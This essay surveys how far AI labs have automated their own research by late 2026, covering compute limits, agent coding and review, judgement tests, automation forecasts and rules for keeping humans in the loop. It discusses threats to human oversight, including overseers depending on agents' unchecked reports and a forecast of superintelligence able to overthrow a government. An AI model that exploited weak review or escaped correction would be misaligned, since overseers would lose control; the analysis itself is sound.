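Expanding the supply of computing power is still much slower than the software loop. A company can copy a better algorithm to all its machines in an afternoon, but more chips require factories, data centres and electricity. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year and that computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold. Together these increase the supply of computing power by roughly 12% a month. If agents doubled the efficiency of training in a month, the growth in hardware would add little to that month's progress.

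AI companies also need chips to earn the revenue, and in 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to serving its users. The leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a time by taking a larger share of it, because most AI chips are still used for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that after that they can keep up their pace only if the whole industry builds faster, and it already invests close to $1 trillion a year. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

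Labour from AI agents is already growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. At those rates, agent labour would take about eight years to grow a hundredfold relative to compute. A fast software loop could produce the same increase much sooner, which would test how well labour can replace chips.

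## When would people stop being central to the work?

How long AI companies will need people depends on which parts of the work people still do. A shortage of chips isn't evidence either way, because it slows research whether people or agents do it. The work includes writing code, reviewing it, choosing what to try next, deciding which results to trust, and authorising the next model. By late 2026, agents were writing most of the code, doing part of the reviewing, and making some of the smaller research decisions. People still picked the problems and decided whether to build and release a new model.

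### From writing code to supervising it

Some Anthropic staff no longer program. One employee told the company in the spring of 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Anthropic also has a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeed, which means the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model isn't an ideal judge of Claude's work, but a rise that large is unlikely to be explained by the judge becoming more lenient.

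OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total days than people. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for helping colleagues debug experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But people still had to steer the agents, intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

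Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure the whole research process, not just coding. In August, Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision.

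That is close to level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI has automated each. At level 4, a person still supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. The AI works with little or no human involvement only at level 5. So the 26% is work that people at Anthropic mostly supervise rather than leave to Claude. The other 74% isn't all done by hand, since AI can do large parts of a task without leading it.

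### Who reviews the code?

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic because engineers produced more code but read no faster. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need the whole working day if those colleagues produced eight times as much.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check proposed code changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before the changes merge. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

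Those bugs had all got past the checks that Anthropic used at the time, so catching a third of them is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the reviewer could replace people. Suppose a project has 100 bugs. Human reviewers catch 90 of them, and Claude catches 80 of those 90 plus 3 of the 10 that people miss. People alone would miss 10 bugs, Claude alone would miss 17, and the two together would miss 7. Anthropic gives no figure for the bugs that people would have caught anyway, or for false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta's experiments are another reason for caution, because the models they tested judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time.

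Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, though not all agree. The company expects that once this is clearly true, people will stop writing code and only review it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for whether oversight can keep up as research accelerates, because capability benchmarks may not show this.

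### Picking problems and trusting results

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This is limited evidence that agents do little planning, because planning would be a small fraction of the output even if they did a lot of it. A decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines.

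Agents have become very good at reproducing published results, a task that bears on trust. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun the work and answer questions about the results. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. But a rerun only shows that the code produces the reported numbers, so a gain that came from a bug like the lower-case one described earlier would still reproduce.

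Anthropic still thinks people are better at picking worthwhile problems, telling sound results from doubtful ones and giving up on approaches that won't work. It has tried to measure a small part of this.

### The 129 detours

In one test, Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

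1. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, meaning a direction that sent the session off course before it got back on track.
2. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step.
3. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. As Anthropic points out, these results don't show that Claude now has better judgement than the company's researchers, because of how it chose the moments.

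Almost anyone would do well against choices already known to be bad. If a model were exactly as good as the researchers, and its choices varied in quality independently of theirs, it would make the better choice 75% of the time when the researcher's choice was in the bottom half of its usual range, and 25% of the time when it was in the top half.

Anthropic also ran the second kind of comparison, on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won about 20% of the time. Both results are slightly below what a model as good as the researcher would get in this example. The example is crude, though, because a model and a researcher looking at the same evidence will often make the same mistake. Allowing for that would move both expected scores towards 50%, which makes the 64% look better and the 20% look worse.

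If a share $q$ of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, the model's overall win rate would be

$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

On these figures, Claude would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in more than about 68% of their decisions ($q$). If they went wrong in 10%, Claude would make the better choice about 24% of the time. This is only a guide, because many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and the 20% is a rough figure for several models.

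The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. The increase is about 17 more wins out of 129, more than chance would usually produce.

The judge had the outcome of the researcher's choice but only a plausible proposal from the model, because nobody carried out the models' suggestions. This probably biased the judge towards the model when the researcher had taken a detour that failed, and towards the researcher when a strong move had worked. Anthropic could avoid this bias by picking moments at random, following the model's suggestion in half of them and the researcher's in the other half, and comparing how far the sessions get.

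### Is judgement one more skill to learn?

Anthropic thinks research judgement might be just another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny or working out what another person believes. But it also thinks more computing power and data may never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more confident. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) starts from mathematics, where models have solved famous problems through persistence and skill at connecting ideas from different fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

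Patel also thinks the ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mainly want methods that train better models, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. Even the Transformer may not have required a great leap. Many researchers already knew before 2017 that attention was useful, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If so, a system good at combining known ideas might have found it.

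Clark asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and leans towards Lego. Clark doubts that models can invent radically new ideas yet, citing the lack of a more impressive example of machine insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's "Move 37" against a human Go champion. Mathematical results since Clark wrote this in May 2026 have weakened that point. Clark thinks models could still improve themselves without radically new ideas, but more slowly.

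Treating judgement like programming is difficult because judgement takes much more computing to check. A unit test takes seconds, but scoring a choice of experiment requires running the experiment, and knowing whether it was the best choice requires running the alternatives too. If each experiment takes 100 GPU-hours, trying eight options for each of 1,000 decisions takes 800,000 GPU-hours. The results would be noisy, and some wouldn't hold for larger models. A proof checker has neither problem, so Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest here. People may not agree on how to score some decisions, such as what the next model should be good at.

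Still, a company has records of many past sessions and how they ended, so it could train a model to predict which next steps will work. These records contain many small decisions and very few large ones, so models will probably learn to steer an experiment long before they learn to choose a research programme.

Researchers also build their judgement on the job, by remembering what failed and why. Current models are poor at this. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with the sceptics that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

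Anthropic's fallback argument is that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good judgement. If setting direction takes 5% of a researcher's time and agents take over the rest, one person could direct up to 20 times as much work. But people would be more central in Cotra's sense, because removing them would stop all the work.

### What the forecasts are about

Published forecasts range from next year to 2040, partly because they are not all about the same event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about the timing. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the more sceptical. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI automates AI research.

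| Forecaster | Date | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | An AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved | Over 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI is as good as the best people at AI research | A couple of years away, possibly a couple of months |
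| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI research is fully automatic | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

OpenAI's date for an automated researcher is a target, and meeting it would leave people in charge because the company defines the researcher as a system that works under human supervision. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous target, an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

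Clark's forecast is about a system that *could* work without people, but a company might have such a system and not use it that way. Clark expects a demonstration with a smaller model first, within a year or two. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that Clark gives a 30% chance by 2027. Clark bases these odds on public information, mostly benchmarks, and admits it isn't yet clear how much of the research, as opposed to the engineering, AI can automate.

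Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. The main reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. Patel also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks has roughly doubled, though METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

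Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what a fixed supply of chips would allow. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI systems will set off a long feedback loop by using the same chips ever more efficiently. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Patel had expected a debate but found they agreed more than that gap suggests, since even Erdil's odds are high enough to call for a plan.

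Erdil's date of 2040 is hard to compare with the other dates because Patel's summary doesn't define "full automation". If the term covers all human work, including physical work, AI research could be automated years earlier without contradicting Erdil.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports one of the most alarming forecasts. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. People would probably stop being necessary to AI research some time before that.

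### Extending a line of task lengths

Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. Clark lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

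$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Anthropic says the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the formula gives these dates:

| Doubling time | A working month (about 167 hours) | A working year (about 2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The predicted date can shift by three years depending on which trend a forecaster extends and how long they assume a task must be to count as research, and the data aren't enough to decide either question.

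*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 blog post by an outside commentator, uses this method to estimate a median of about three years to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. But its best guess is that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning and can't keep expanding it as quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing power.

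The post also estimates that horizons would reach about six months in early 2028 if the fast trend continued, and that this would let companies do research about twice as fast. METR found roughly that speedup at Anthropic in October 2026, when the same trend would have given a horizon of only about 60 hours. A forecaster can therefore predict the trend correctly and still misjudge how much a given horizon speeds up research.

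A 50% success rate is also low for unsupervised work. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/H}$, where $H$ is its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

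Growth at the 80% level may also be slower. Commenters on the blog post noticed that the 80% horizons of recent models had stayed close to their earlier trend while the 50% horizons rose much faster, and some METR staff suspected measurement noise in the higher figures. A few months later, Anthropic wrote that the trend looks the same at 80%. If the commenters are right, forecasts based on the 50% trend predict dates that are too early for any work that has to be reliable.

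Epoch AI objects that the tasks leave out much of the job. Training a small model is very different from coordinating five projects and a million lines of code "without a clear criterion for success or failure". Forecasters extrapolate the horizon because they can measure it, but the parts of research that are hardest to measure may also be the last that AI learns.

Even the part of this question that can be measured is getting harder to measure. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. To follow the trend in how long models can work up to a working month, METR needs tasks that take a skilled person a month, and people have to attempt those tasks to establish how long they take.

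Epoch AI would rather track the share of research tasks that AI has automated, as Anthropic now does. That measure covers more of the job, but it is no safer to extrapolate. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, a pace that would take it to 100% in a year or two, but the remaining tasks are likely to be harder. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. The list of tasks could also become outdated, because AI systems might do research without some steps that people need, such as writing memos for each other.

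### People who stay because a rule says so

Companies decide when to remove people from a job, and they can do so before or after AI can do it well. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models. Others in the industry want rules that would slow the removal of people from such work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would lengthen a short development cycle by a much larger proportion than a long one. If a new generation takes six months, the wait adds between a third and a half to that time. If AI has cut the cycle to two months, the wait at least doubles it.

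Restricting a model wouldn't necessarily give people more of the work, because older models could continue the research. Something like this happened at OpenAI in August, after the company restricted its Astra model over signs of critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

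Reason reported in November that Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would be hard to define. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next one. A ban on all such help would outlaw ordinary programming at every AI company. If the law banned only research done without people, a company could comply by having one person approve whatever the agents produce.

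Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, has suggested a simpler rule, which Willison (2026) quotes. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, but thinks a company that wants to slow it should follow this rule. The frontier could still advance under the rule, though Howard says that "by definition" it couldn't. The leading company could make progress with its second-best model and its own staff, and a rival could use the best model to overtake it. The rule would then apply to the rival, so it would limit any one company's lead more than it would limit progress.

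In June 2026, Anthropic announced hidden limits on how well Claude Fable 5 would help outside users with frontier AI development, while its own researchers kept using its best models. It withdrew the policy after researchers objected.

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would mostly change who is ahead. It also admits that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A rule about people's role in the work would be even harder to enforce from outside, because an inspector who found a data centre could measure its power use but couldn't tell who chose the experiments. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems, which would help them check this.

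Keeping people in the process is useful only if they understand what they approve. If agents write the code, run the experiments and summarise the results, whoever authorises the next model depends on the agents' account of that work. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Clark illustrates the danger with a method for keeping AI systems aligned that works 99.9% of the time. If nobody corrects its errors, its reliability falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. A person can prevent that decline by finding and fixing the errors between generations, but not by only signing the approval form.
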